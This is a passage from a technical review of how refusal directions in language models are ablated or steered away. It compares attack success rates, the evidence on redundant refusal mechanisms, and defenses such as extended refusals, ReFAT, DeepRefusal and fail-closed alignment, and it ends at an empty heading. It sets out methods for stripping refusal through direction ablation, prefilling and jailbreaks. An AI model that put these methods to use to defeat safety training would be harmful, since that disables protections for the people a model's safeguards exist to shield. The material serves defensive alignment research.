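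In Gemma, the reactivated features were spread over many tokens, with only 16 percent on the opening marker. Prakash and colleagues also set the features to high values at that marker while the model answered harmless questions. Gemma began to warn that meditation is potentially harmful and, at higher values, refused to discuss it. Llama only produced an occasional stray "no". So these features can cause refusal, at least in Gemma.

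Neither result amounts to case 3. The researchers picked the features because their vectors lay close to the refusal direction, so direction ablation would delete at least the part of their output that lies along it. Wollschläger and colleagues got harmful answers to 78.6 percent of requests from Gemma 2 2B by ablating one direction, more than twice the rate Prakash and colleagues got by ablating thousands of features. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different prompts and judges, but it is consistent with a backup that writes mostly along the direction it is supposed to replace.

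There is also some doubt about the features themselves. Prakash and colleagues cite earlier work in which two sparse autoencoders, trained on the same data from different random starting points, shared only about 30 percent of their features. Many of the features in their own study seemed to concern punctuation or programming, topics with no obvious link to refusal.

### Several directions that control refusal

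If a model already had several refusal directions, a backup would at least have another direction to write to when one was ablated. To find such directions, Wollschläger and colleagues started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step to meet three goals: ablating it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it should leave the model's answers to harmless requests unchanged.

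They then extended the search from single directions to whole regions. A concept cone is the set of all vectors

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

where b₁ to b_N are perpendicular unit vectors. The aim was for every direction in the cone to control refusal, including mixtures of the b vectors. To test a cone, the researchers drew 256 directions from it at random and ablated each one separately. They found cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions became much less effective at the fifth dimension. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported higher-dimensional cones, possibly because their residual streams have more room (5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter model, against 1,536 in the smallest).

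The directions in a five-dimensional refusal cone appear to be single points of failure rather than backups for one another. The researchers counted a direction as a refusal direction only if ablating it alone made the model answer. If another direction could have sustained refusal by itself, the model would still have refused, and the ablated direction wouldn't have counted.

The directions in a cone might also be different views of one mechanism, since ablating either of two perpendicular refusal directions can weaken the signal along the other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions r and s are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other unchanged in every layer:

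cos(h, s) = cos(h after ablating r, s), and the same with r and s exchanged

The search enforced this only approximately, by penalizing any change over the first 90 percent of the layers. It still found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction and of one another.

This comes close to case 3, because a second signal survives the ablation of the first. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the difference-in-means direction barely changed the signal along the first independent direction. The model still gave harmful answers to 78.6 percent of requests, so for most of them the surviving signal was too weak to produce a refusal, or later layers used it too little. Ablating the independent direction alone produced an attack success rate of roughly 36 percent, even though the main signal was still there.

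When the researchers ablated several independent directions at once, attack success rose with each one they added. With four or more, it exceeded the rate from ablating the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no similar gain. The independent directions seem to capture different parts of refusal, and the steady rise suggests their contributions add up.

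The model may not normally use the directions that optimization finds. Ahmad and colleagues note an unresolved dispute over whether edits to a few dimensions can work through pathways that are dormant in ordinary use. Wollschläger and colleagues checked this by searching for strings of text that would suppress the first independent direction when appended to a harmful prompt. Prompts with the strings they found got harmful answers 36 percent of the time, so ordinary input can reach this direction. However, they optimized every direction toward the same target answers, which came from the model with its difference-in-means direction ablated. This may have steered the search toward related mechanisms.

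### Directions for different kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for different reasons, and one kind of refusal might compensate for the loss of another. The eleven categories that Joad and colleagues compared included hate speech and crime, as well as requests that treat the model as human, leave out necessary information, or ask for something it can't do. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for hate speech and crime were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.92, but the direction for incomplete requests had a similarity of only 0.13 with the one for general safety refusals.

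Later layers respond to all of these directions. Adding enough of any one of them made Gemma refuse nearly every harmful prompt and nearly every harmless one. This held even for the direction for incomplete requests, although 100 units along it add only about 13 units along the general safety direction. These results meet part of the reader condition, but they don't show that the model can refuse without the safety direction, because later layers could turn the added signal into one along that direction. A direct test would add the direction for incomplete requests while ablating the safety direction at every layer.

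Ablation separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. After Joad and colleagues ablated a direction computed from safety prompts, Gemma refused none of the 47 test prompts in each of the hate speech, crime and inappropriate-content categories. It still refused 34 to 45 percent of the prompts in four categories unrelated to safety. The surviving refusals were of requests such as transcribing a missing audio file, so they don't protect against harmful requests such as writing malware.

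Directions computed from single categories were surprisingly poor at removing refusals in general. In Gemma, ablating the hate-speech direction turned only 0.4 percent of refusals across all categories into answers, and ablating the best of the eleven category directions turned 14.1 percent. Another single direction, computed from short questions that the model had refused crisply, removed 81.1 percent of refusals in the same model, including 96.9 percent of those based on safety or content policy. The category directions therefore did poorly because they missed most of the refusal signal, not because the model was highly redundant. A failed ablation is evidence of redundancy only if the ablated direction was a good estimate of the refusal signal.

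The quality of an estimated direction can depend on which prompts happen to be used. The study's headline results of 69.5 to 87.1 percent are the best for each model. According to the paper's appendix, the 87.1 percent for Qwen 7B came from a fixed set of prompts from one dataset rather than a mixture of all eleven categories. Directions computed from an even mixture removed 35.0 percent of refusals in Qwen 7B, 37.9 percent in Llama 3 8B and 45.8 percent in Gemma 2 9B, averaged over five random draws of prompts. The five draws in Qwen ranged from 16.8 to 63.8 percent, but an attacker can try several sets and keep the best.

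The eleven directions may also consist mostly of the same features. Using a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, Joad and colleagues listed, for each category, the 1,000 features that best separated refused prompts from harmless ones. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared on all eleven lists. Most categories were compared with the same harmless prompts, which may account for some of the overlap. Still, shared features would explain how directions can differ in geometry without belonging to separate mechanisms, since each direction could weight the same features differently.

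The remaining differences are partly in how a model refuses. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes splitting the refusal direction of Gemma 2 9B into components for different categories. Ablating one component at layer 31 reduced explicit refusals of harmful prompts from 100 to 75 percent. In another 15 percent of cases the model deflected by changing the subject or reframing the request, and in the remaining 10 percent it neither refused nor deflected. A test that counts only explicit refusals would therefore overstate how much the ablation weakened refusal.

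### One ablation still defeats refusal

A better test of redundancy is to ablate one well-estimated direction and count harmful answers. Coalson and Hong (2026) did this in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* with four chat models that had no special defense. They used 200 harmful prompts, and a separate model judged whether each answer was harmful. They estimated the direction in two ways, by difference in means and by Wollschläger and colleagues' optimization method.

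| Model | No ablation | Difference in means | Optimized direction | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 1.0% | 66.5% | 63.5% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 92.0% | 93.0% | 92.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.5% | 60.0% | 44.0% | 52.0% |

Coalson and Hong call such models "fail-open", an engineering term for a safety device that stops protecting when part of it fails, like an electric lock that opens in a power cut. They accept that refusal involves several features but conclude that any redundancy these features provide isn't functional.

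The lower figures for Llama-2 7B and Gemma 2 9B might reflect a partial backup. But an attack counts as unsuccessful whenever the answer isn't harmful, even if it is useless or incoherent. Wollschläger and colleagues also tested the same two methods on Gemma 2 9B, with a different set of prompts and a different judge, and measured success rates of 79.1 and 76.8 percent. The 52 percent may therefore be due more to the test than to the model.

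Attackers without access to a model's weights can exploit the same weakness to some extent. Coalson and Hong studied six kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusal training, and found that all six weakened the activations along the refusal direction, by up to 83 percent. A real backup would make these attacks harder too.

### How many directions can exist without a backup

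A model can have several refusal directions and still lose refusal when an attacker ablates one of them. Suppose that a model uses the directions r and s in one of three ways:

| Arrangement | Signal on a harmful request | The model refuses if | After ablating r | After ablating s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copies | 2r and 2s | either projection exceeds 1 | refuses | refuses |
| Shared load | 0.6r and 0.6s | the projections add up to more than 1 | answers | answers |
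| Chain | 2s, which a later component converts into 2r | the projection on r exceeds 1 | answers | answers |

Only separate copies provide functional redundancy, and ablating the combined direction (r + s)/√2 would defeat even those. When r and s share the load, either signal alone reaches only 0.6, which is below the threshold. In a chain, s affects refusal only through r, so ablating either direction stops the refusal.

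If an experimenter adds 2r or 2s to a harmless request early enough in the network, the model refuses in all three arrangements, so adding a direction doesn't distinguish them. The experimenter supplies a strong signal, whereas a backup would have to produce one itself after the loss of r. Studies that find many directions capable of causing refusal therefore show much less about redundancy than the number of directions might suggest.

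Real models show signs of both a shared load and a chain. Attack success rose as Wollschläger and colleagues ablated more independent directions, which fits a shared load with some requests close to the threshold and others well above it. If the directions had been separate copies, refusal should have held until the last sufficient copy was gone.

Coalson and Hong saw a similar pattern in a comparison version of their training method, which removed only one refusal direction at a time from Llama 3 8B and left the earlier ones available. They identified ten refusal directions in the trained model. For five of these, adding the direction alone to harmless prompts reduced the share that the model answered to below 80 percent. But as they ablated the ten cumulatively, attack success climbed steadily from 0 to 97 percent.

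The features in Llama 3.1 8B look more like a chain. After finding their original 110 features, Prakash and colleagues used a statistical model of how pairs of features interact to find about 450 more. Ablating only the new features produced harmful answers to 330 of 372 prompts. This switched off an average of 12 percent of the active original features and cut the strength of the rest by 81 percent. Ablating either group can defeat refusal, apparently because the original features depend heavily on the new ones. This explanation doesn't apply to Gemma, where ablating only the new features produced just eight harmful answers.

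Ordinary safety training does little to encourage separate copies of a model's refusal signal. One sufficient signal already produces the full reward for refusing, so a second copy would not change the training score unless something sometimes removed the first.

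## Recovery while the answer is being written

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token it produces becomes input for the next. This gives the model a second way to recover from direction ablation. Even if no later layer compensated while it was writing a disturbed passage, the model can process that passage as input and correct itself in the text that follows.

The text a model has already written is a promising place for a backup, because direction ablation removes r from the activations but doesn't change the text. That text could serve the same role as the signal along s in the earlier toy model, although the model still has to process it with r ablated.

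### Resistance to activation steering

The best-documented case involves activation steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream instead of deleting a direction from it:

h' = h + b·v

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to add two fractions or fold a fitted sheet. While a model answered, they added a vector v for an unrelated concept, taken from a sparse autoencoder, at one layer and at every token the model generated. For each vector, they adjusted the strength b until the model's first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Much weaker steering hardly changed the answers, and much stronger steering produced gibberish.

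A separate model scored the answers. It split each answer into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started over, with words such as "wait, that's not right", and rated each attempt on how well it addressed the question and avoided the added topic. An answer counted as a recovery if it contained at least two attempts and the last scored higher than the first.

In one example, the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it toward body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again. The second attempt scored 75, up from 0 for the first, though it still mentioned Snell's law, which belongs to optics.

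Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4 percent of 4,877 answers and recovered, meaning the restart improved the answer, in 3.8 percent. The four smaller models (Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters) started over in at most 1.2 percent of answers and recovered in less than 1 percent. The study included only one large model, so McKenzie and colleagues can't tell whether size, architecture or training explains the gap.

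The true recovery rate may be higher, because the scoring misses answers that gradually return to the topic without saying so. The researchers tried a judge that looked for gradual recovery, but its scores were too high. The answers it rated highest averaged 8.2 out of 10, while a human gave the same answers 3.3.

In a control without steering, none of the 7,892 answers contained a restart, so the restarts are a response to the steering. In a second control, steering with vectors computed from Wikipedia article titles gave a recovery rate of 3.6 percent, so recovery doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders.

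### What triggers a restart

To find features involved in the restarts, McKenzie and colleagues compared the model's activity on matching questions and answers with its activity on shuffled pairs, in which each answer belonged to a different question. This gave 26 features. Setting them to zero during steering reduced the share of answers with repeated attempts from 7.4 to 5.5 percent and the recovery rate from 3.8 to 2.8 percent. Removing random features with similar activity did not produce these reductions, and the recovery rate was 4.2 percent.

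These features contribute to the restarts, but three quarters of the restarts happen without them. Roughly half of the features were no more active on mismatched answers than on matching ones. On 20 new questions, removing all 26 features lowered the recovery rate from 5.0 to 3.8 percent, a difference of three answers out of about 240 in each condition.

Restarting doesn't seem to require detecting the steering itself. McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of a steered model's off-topic answers, placed them at the start of an unsteered model's answers, and let it continue. The unsteered model corrected itself in 7.0 to 13.5 percent of cases, and about 95 percent of its corrections improved the answer. Under continuous steering, the model corrected itself on the same questions in only 2 to 3 percent of cases and succeeded about half the time. The comparison somewhat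 favors the unsteered model, because long off-topic passages come from questions on which the steered model had failed to correct itself early. Still, the text alone is enough to trigger a correction, as one would expect if the repair runs across tokens, and continued steering interferes with that repair.

Another experiment examined how the model stays on topic after a restart while the steering continues. Answers that continued from an ordinary on-topic passage scored 30.4 on average, against 8.7 without one. Text that followed the model's own corrections scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues infer that recent on-topic words explain only about half of the recovery. Selection could explain part of the remaining gap, though, because they took the corrections from answers that had already improved.

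Recovery became more common when the prompt told the model to stop and get back on track if it went off-topic. With this instruction, Llama-3.3-70B started over in 31.7 percent of answers and recovered in 14.8 percent. An attacker can leave the instruction out, just as they can leave out Llama-2's system prompt.

Training had a more limited effect. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on synthetic answers that went off-topic and then included a correction, counting only the correction toward the training loss so that the model wouldn't learn to wander. With more of these examples, the model started over more often, but the share of restarts that helped stayed about the same. Steering the model during training, which they didn't do, might have taught it to recover under a disturbance instead of just imitating the phrases of a correction.

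A model can also detect steering without resisting it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations. The best model detected 95.5 percent of additions and raised no false alarms. On factual questions, however, steering toward a wrong answer succeeded 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points more often in each of the five trained models they tested than in the original models. This is partly because strong steering made some of the original models incoherent, and incoherent answers didn't count as successes. The training also raised one model's compliance with harmful requests from 1 to 23 percent, even without steering.

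The detection may at least survive an attack on refusal. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces a similar ability to post-training and finds that it survives refusal ablation. But that is an ability to detect added vectors, and it is not known whether a model could detect a removed one.

### From off-topic steering to direction ablation

Direction ablation differs from off-topic steering in ways that mostly favor the attacker. Steering adds a fixed vector at one layer, and later layers can counteract it, whereas ablation deletes any such response along r. Steering toward body positions also leaves intact the mechanisms for answering a question about probability, so the model can return to the question. Ablating the refusal direction damages the response that the model would need in order to recover.

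For the result to carry over to refusal, the model would have to detect that something was wrong with the disturbed text. An answer about body positions clearly doesn't fit a question about probability, but instructions for making malware do fit a request for malware. The model would therefore need to detect that the text is harmful, not just whether it is relevant. McKenzie and colleagues excluded abstract features from their experiments, including one for politely rejecting requests, because models have trouble detecting abstract steering as abnormal. This suggests that recovery is less likely when the steering targets refusal.

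The model would then have to turn this recognition into a refusal without using r, and do so before it has given working instructions. An attacker can also cut off the answer where the model restarts, or write the answer's opening words, which is called prefilling and is also used to test models trained to withstand ablation. McKenzie and colleagues list steering toward harmful content as an open question.

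### When the reasoning is disturbed too

Reasoning models give a closer test, because they write a long chain of thought before they answer, and a refusal can take shape anywhere in it. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B against its refusal direction on 100 harmful requests, all of which it normally refused. They varied what happened to the chain of thought:

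| Chain of thought | Steering during the answer | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Written without steering | yes | 39% |
| Removed | yes | 70% |
| Written under steering | yes | 94% |
| Written under steering | no | 48% |

Reasoning the model wrote before the disturbance preserved many refusals, so text can work as a backup. But reasoning written under steering made the attack stronger, and it still led the model to answer 48 percent of requests after the steering stopped. An attacker who edits the weights disturbs every token the model writes, which corresponds to the 94 percent case. The only undisturbed text left is the prompt, and the attacker usually writes that too. These results come from a single model and from subtracting a vector, which is not quite the same as ablation.

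Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) used ablation on four reasoning models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*. Harmful compliance rose in all four, though less reliably than in chat models that answer immediately, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30 percent of their original value. Some of the apparent resistance may come from the scoring, which counted unfinished answers as harmless.

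The ablation changed the reasoning as well as the answer. Before the ablation, GPT-OSS-20B cited its policy and refused a request about a drug laboratory. Afterwards, its reasoning included speculation that the user might be a scientist, and it helped with the request.

Small differences early in the text can determine whether a model refuses. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was given a request about identity theft, it refused in all 15 continuations of an opening sentence that described someone asking for this information. It almost always complied when the opening described the model as trying to figure out how someone might do it. A chain of thought can therefore preserve the effect of an early disturbance as well as it preserves a refusal that begins in the first sentence.

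### Extended-refusal training

A trained version of the idea changes the form of refusals. Chat models usually refuse immediately and in similar words. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that this uniformity concentrates refusal in a single direction. They trained models to give longer refusals with three parts: a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal, and an ethical explanation.

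GPT-4o wrote such refusals for 4,289 harmful prompts. The researchers added 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers, to keep the models useful, and fine-tuned three chat models on the combined 10,000 examples. They then attacked the original and trained models in the same way. For each model, they computed a difference-in-means direction at every layer and at several token positions in the prompt, and kept the one whose removal reduced refusal the most while leaving more than 70 percent of answers coherent. The test meets the first requirement for an adaptive attacker because they re-estimated the direction on the trained models, but they did not repeat the removal.

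The refusal rates below come from 550 harmful questions. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Refusal before ablation | Refusal after | Coherent answers after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, original | 100.0 | 20.7 | 100.0 | 47.5 | 46.8 |
| Llama-2 7B, extended | 100.0 | 92.7 | 89.1 | 46.4 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100.0 | 65.6 | 64.0 |
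| Qwen2.5 3B, extended | 100.0 | 90.9 | 98.7 | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, original | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100.0 | 60.9 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, extended | 100.0 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

Ablation cut refusal by 78 to 80 points in the original models and by 3 to 9 points in the trained ones. The training itself lowered MMLU scores by only 0.6 to 1.3 points. Ablating the trained models lowered them by 4.6 points in Llama-2 7B and 5.2 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, but only 0.5 in Qwen2.5 3B.

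### Preserved refusal or a partly broken model

The judge labeled each answer safe or unsafe, so incoherent answers could inflate the refusal scores, as in Coalson and Hong's test. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, show that such scores can be misleading. One defended model in their tests had a harm score of 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it also refused 86 percent of harmless requests. Abu Shairah and colleagues do not report a refusal rate for harmless requests.

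Their models also show signs of damage. Ablating the trained Qwen2.5 1.5B raised its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, from 26.7 to 49.5, while ablating the original raised it only from 24.1 to 24.7. The trained model also had the highest refusal rate after ablation.

But incoherence can't explain most of the result. If the coherence figures describe the same answers, and the judge counted every incoherent one as a refusal, subtracting those still leaves refusal rates of about 82 percent in Llama-2 7B, 90 percent in Qwen2.5 3B and 93 percent in Qwen2.5 1.5B, far above the 14 to 21 percent of the original models.

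A coherent answer can also be safe without being a refusal. An ablated model might write only the neutral overview it learned in training, and a safe/unsafe judge would count this as a success. Ablation sometimes turns refusals into this kind of evasion, like the deflections in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*. Deflection may be good enough for keeping dangerous instructions out of an answer, but it is weaker evidence that the trained behavior survived.

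Abu Shairah and colleagues attribute the defense to refusal being spread more widely across the model's activations. They measured the distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, ablation shrank this distance by 38 percent in the original model and by 13 percent in the trained one. But a larger distance doesn't reliably correspond to more refusal across models. After ablation, the distance was 83 in the original Llama-2 7B, which refused 21 percent of harmful questions, and only 61 in the trained version, which refused 93 percent.

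The timing of the refusal may matter more. An ordinary chat model starts refusing with its first word, so its activations at the end of the prompt already reflect the coming refusal. A model trained on extended refusals starts with an overview, much as it would for a harmless question, and refuses several sentences later. A direction computed from the prompt could easily miss whatever produces that later refusal. The overview itself might trigger the refusal, since in the training data an overview of a harmful topic was always followed by one. That would be repair across tokens in the full sense. One could test this by giving the ablated model a ready-made overview and checking whether it goes on to refuse, but Abu Shairah and colleagues report no such experiment.

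Llama-3.3-70B sometimes recovers from steering without having been trained to, which suggests that large models may have some general capacity to correct their own text. However, it recovers in only about one answer in 26. Extended refusals survive ablation in more than nine answers out of ten, but only after deliberate training, and in three models of at most 7 billion parameters. According to Brugere and colleagues, the original evaluation of extended refusals covered one ablation attack and no competing defenses.

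An attacker could then compute a second direction from the ablated model, where harmful and harmless prompts still differ, or estimate the direction from tokens in the answer just before the explicit refusal. Yamaguchi and colleagues already computed refusal directions from the text of a chain of thought, so moving the refusal to a later token doesn't prevent an attacker from finding its direction.

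## Training a model to keep a behavior after ablation

Some defenses ablate refusal directions during training and still require the model to refuse, which favors storing refusal more than once. ReFAT ablates one direction, DeepRefusal ablates one at random layers and token positions, and fail-closed alignment ablates every refusal direction found so far.

### ReFAT: refusing with one direction missing

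ReFAT, short for refusal feature adversarial training, grew out of research on jailbreak prompts. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) compared models' activations on harmful requests with their activations on jailbroken versions of them. The jailbreaks moved the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they restored the projection on that direction to its normal value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks lost nearly all their effect. They concluded that ablating the direction during training could replace many kinds of jailbreak and take much less computation than generating the prompts.

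The training loss has three terms:

L = −p · E[log P(refusal | harmful request, direction ablated)]
 − (1 − p) · E[log P(refusal | harmful request)]
 − E[log P(helpful answer | harmless request)]

Here p is the probability of ablating the direction on a given training step, and E is the average over training examples. Minimizing L makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests with and without the ablation, and to help with harmless ones. Yu and colleagues set p to 0.5. Because the direction changes as the weights are updated, they recomputed it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They used a separate direction for each layer and ablated these directions in roughly the last three quarters of the network.

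For the test, they replaced the projection on each direction with its average on harmless requests. They didn't set it to zero because this had degraded the models' performance in early trials, and harmless requests in Llama 3 8B have projections well away from zero. The table gives attack success rates under this ablation, in percent:

| Model | Original | Refusal training only | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
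| Llama 3 8B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 |

The models in the middle column trained on the same examples without ablation, so comparing the last two columns shows what the ablation added. It accounts for nearly all of the improvement in Llama 3 8B, but in Gemma 7B about two thirds came from the extra refusal examples alone. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the ReFAT models complied at least as often as the models with refusal training only.

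The attack still affected how the ReFAT models answered. When asked how to steal someone's identity, Llama 3 8B opened in a playful tone with or without ReFAT, but the ReFAT version then declined. This response resembles the delayed refusals that Abu Shairah and colleagues trained deliberately, but Yu and colleagues give only a few examples of such responses.

Other researchers have had trouble confirming these results. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it had no official code and they couldn't reliably reproduce its results. DeepRefusal reports that a version of Llama 3 8B trained with recomputed directions, as in ReFAT, still gave harmful answers to 75.8 percent of requests after ablation. It attributes this to the recomputed directions being unstable and often failing to control refusal. Yu and colleagues also don't specify whether they re-estimated the attack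 direction on each trained model, which can make a large difference.

### DeepRefusal: removing the direction at random places

DeepRefusal uses one direction, computed once on the original model. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, ablate it at random during training:

h' = h − Q · M · r(r·h)

For each layer, the method sets Q to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise. It draws M the same way for each token position within the layer. It removes the direction only where both are 1, which has probability p², so the recommended setting of p = 0.5 removes it at about a quarter of all places. The method makes separate draws for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream.

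Some training examples also begin with the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model has to continue with a refusal. These examples prepare it for prefilling attacks.

Xie and colleagues attacked the trained models with the original model's refusal direction and with a direction re-estimated from the trained model. The results below are percentages for Llama 3 8B. The last column gives the refusal rate on 200 harmless requests that sound dangerous.

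| p | Places ablated in training | Attack success, original direction | Attack success, fresh direction | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 56.6 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 11.1 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 49 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

At p = 0.3, the model seems to have moved refusal to another direction without making it redundant. Ablating the old direction did little, but ablating a newly estimated one removed refusal almost as well as before. At p = 0.5, ablating a newly estimated direction failed too. Xie and colleagues don't explain why the result changes so sharply between these two settings. More frequent ablation in training also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

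Attacks using fresh directions succeeded 0.0 percent of the time in Gemma 7B and 0.2 percent in the main test on Llama 3 8B, but 36.9 percent in Llama 2 7B. The original direction had a success rate of 0.0 percent in Llama 2 7B, so testing only that direction would have missed the weakness.

Xie and colleagues then tried several other ways of constructing a refusal direction for Llama 3 8B, including two based on the refusal cones of Wollschläger and colleagues. None raised attack success above 1.3 percent. These attacks differed only in how they constructed the direction, and none followed the first ablation with a second. DeepRefusal also ablates only one fixed direction in training, so the model is never trained to refuse with two directions removed.

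### Fail-closed alignment: removing every direction found so far

Coalson and Hong designed their method to build redundancy into refusal. They call it "fail-closed" alignment, in contrast to the "fail-open" refusal of ordinary chat models. In each of ten rounds, they search for a direction whose ablation makes the current model answer harmful requests. The search starts from a difference-in-means direction and refines it with Wollschläger and colleagues' optimization method. They then ablate the new direction together with all earlier ones and train the model to refuse anyway.

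Removing several directions takes some care because they can overlap. Coalson and Hong convert the directions r₁ to r_k into perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space, and use these as the columns of a matrix Q. Joint ablation is then

h' = h − QQᵀh

With one direction, this is the ordinary formula, but the conversion matters with two or more. In the three-dimensional toy model, take r₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and r₂ = (1, 0, 0). Ablating r₁ from h = (2, 6, 7) leaves (−1.6, 1.2, 7). Ablating r₂ from the result leaves (0, 1.2, 7), which reintroduces a projection of 0.96 on r₁. Joint ablation gives (0, 0, 7), which has no projection on either direction.

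The loss for harmful requests is

L_refuse = −Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_<t, joint ablation)

where x is the request, y_t is token t of a refusal, and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. Minimizing this loss makes the refusal more likely while all the directions found so far are missing, at every layer and token position.

A second loss keeps the model's behavior on harmless requests close to that of the original model:

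L_keep = Σ_t KL(P₀(· | x, y_<t) ‖ P(· | x, y_<t))

P₀ gives the original model's probabilities for the next token, and P gives those of the model in training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P is from P₀ and is zero when they are identical. L_keep is computed without ablation. The total loss is L_refuse + λL_keep, and Coalson and Hong set λ to 1. When they trained Gemma 2 2B without L_keep (λ = 0), it complied with only 40.8 percent of harmless requests, and four jailbreaks had an average success rate of 0.1 percent. With λ at 2, compliance was 94.5 percent and attack success was still only 1.8 percent.

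The training set contains 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 4,700 harmless requests with helpful answers. The original model wrote nearly all of these responses, because Coalson and Hong worried that text from another model would teach a new style instead of a new way to refuse. They made an exception for Llama 2 7B, which already refused many harmless requests. Keeping it close to its original behavior would have preserved that fault, so they trained it on example answers instead, some from Llama 3 8B.

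### Joint or one-at-a-time ablation

Joint ablation during training made Llama 3 8B much more resistant to the attack. The comparison version described earlier was trained with only the newest direction ablated in each round. When Coalson and Hong ablated all ten of its directions, its attack success rate reached 97 percent. In the model trained with joint ablation, the same test raised the rate only from 0 to 1 percent.

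The model learns different things under the two training losses. Suppose it initially refuses using a direction r. In the first round, the researchers ablate r, and the model learns to refuse using another direction, s. In the second round, they find s. If they now ablate only s, the model can go back to using r, and it never has to refuse without both. If they ablate r and s together, it has to learn to use a third direction. After ten rounds of joint ablation, the model has been trained to refuse with all ten directions ablated. Coalson and Hong offer a similar explanation, that ablating one direction at a time concentrates refusal in fewer directions because the model can reuse the earlier ones.

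The test used harmful requests that were not in the training set, so the model learned more than a list of requests to refuse. But the test removed the same ten directions that training had removed, so it is much weaker evidence about the effect of removing other directions. The model still refused with all ten directions gone, so it must have at least one other mechanism for refusing, which an attacker would try to find next.

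Coalson and Hong found some further evidence of redundancy by zeroing individual neurons that mattered for harmful requests but not for ordinary ones. In three of four original models, zeroing them raised the attack success rate to at least 85 percent while accuracy on general tests fell by less than 8 percent. The fail-closed models typically lost about 19 percent of their accuracy before attack success passed 85 percent. In the fail-closed Llama 3 8B, attack success reached only 78 percent after accuracy had fallen by nearly a quarter.

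### The directions that barely activate

The first five directions in Llama 3 8B look like signals that the model uses on ordinary inputs. Their cosine similarity with the activations was 0.07 to 0.08 on harmful requests and at most 0.03 on harmless ones. GCG, a jailbreak that appends an optimized string to the request, weakened all five by only 10 to 15 percent. Two other jailbreaks, AutoDAN and PAIR, weakened the first two directions by 53 to 58 percent and the next three by 25 to 45 percent.

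Directions six to ten had similarities near zero on every kind of prompt. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds pushed refusal into nonlinear mechanisms, which a search for directions would miss. For example, a model could refuse when its projections on two directions are both positive or both negative. Harmful and harmless requests could then have the same average projection on each direction, so a difference-in-means estimate would find nothing. The paper doesn't test for such mechanisms.

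The search itself could also produce the near-zero values. It accepts a new direction as long as the part outside the span of the earlier ones has a length above 0.00001, so the sixth direction might overlap almost completely with the first five. Coalson and Hong measured activation only along the new part, which might be little more than noise if it is tiny.

Some of the later directions carry information about whether a request is harmful. In the final Llama 3 8B model, eight of the ten directions activated reliably more on harmful requests than on harmless ones, so at least three of the last five did, even if the differences are small.

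Far fewer directions can cause a refusal by themselves. When Coalson and Hong added the directions to harmless requests one at a time, five of the ten reduced compliance below 80 percent in Llama 3 8B, six in Gemma 2 2B and four in Gemma 2 9B. Only two or three in each model reduced it below 10 percent, so ten rounds of training don't produce ten strong refusal directions. Robustness to jailbreaks also stopped improving before the tenth round in Gemma 2 2B, where the average success rate of the four strongest jailbreaks fell from 54.8 to 1.2 percent by round seven.

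### Attacks with fresh directions

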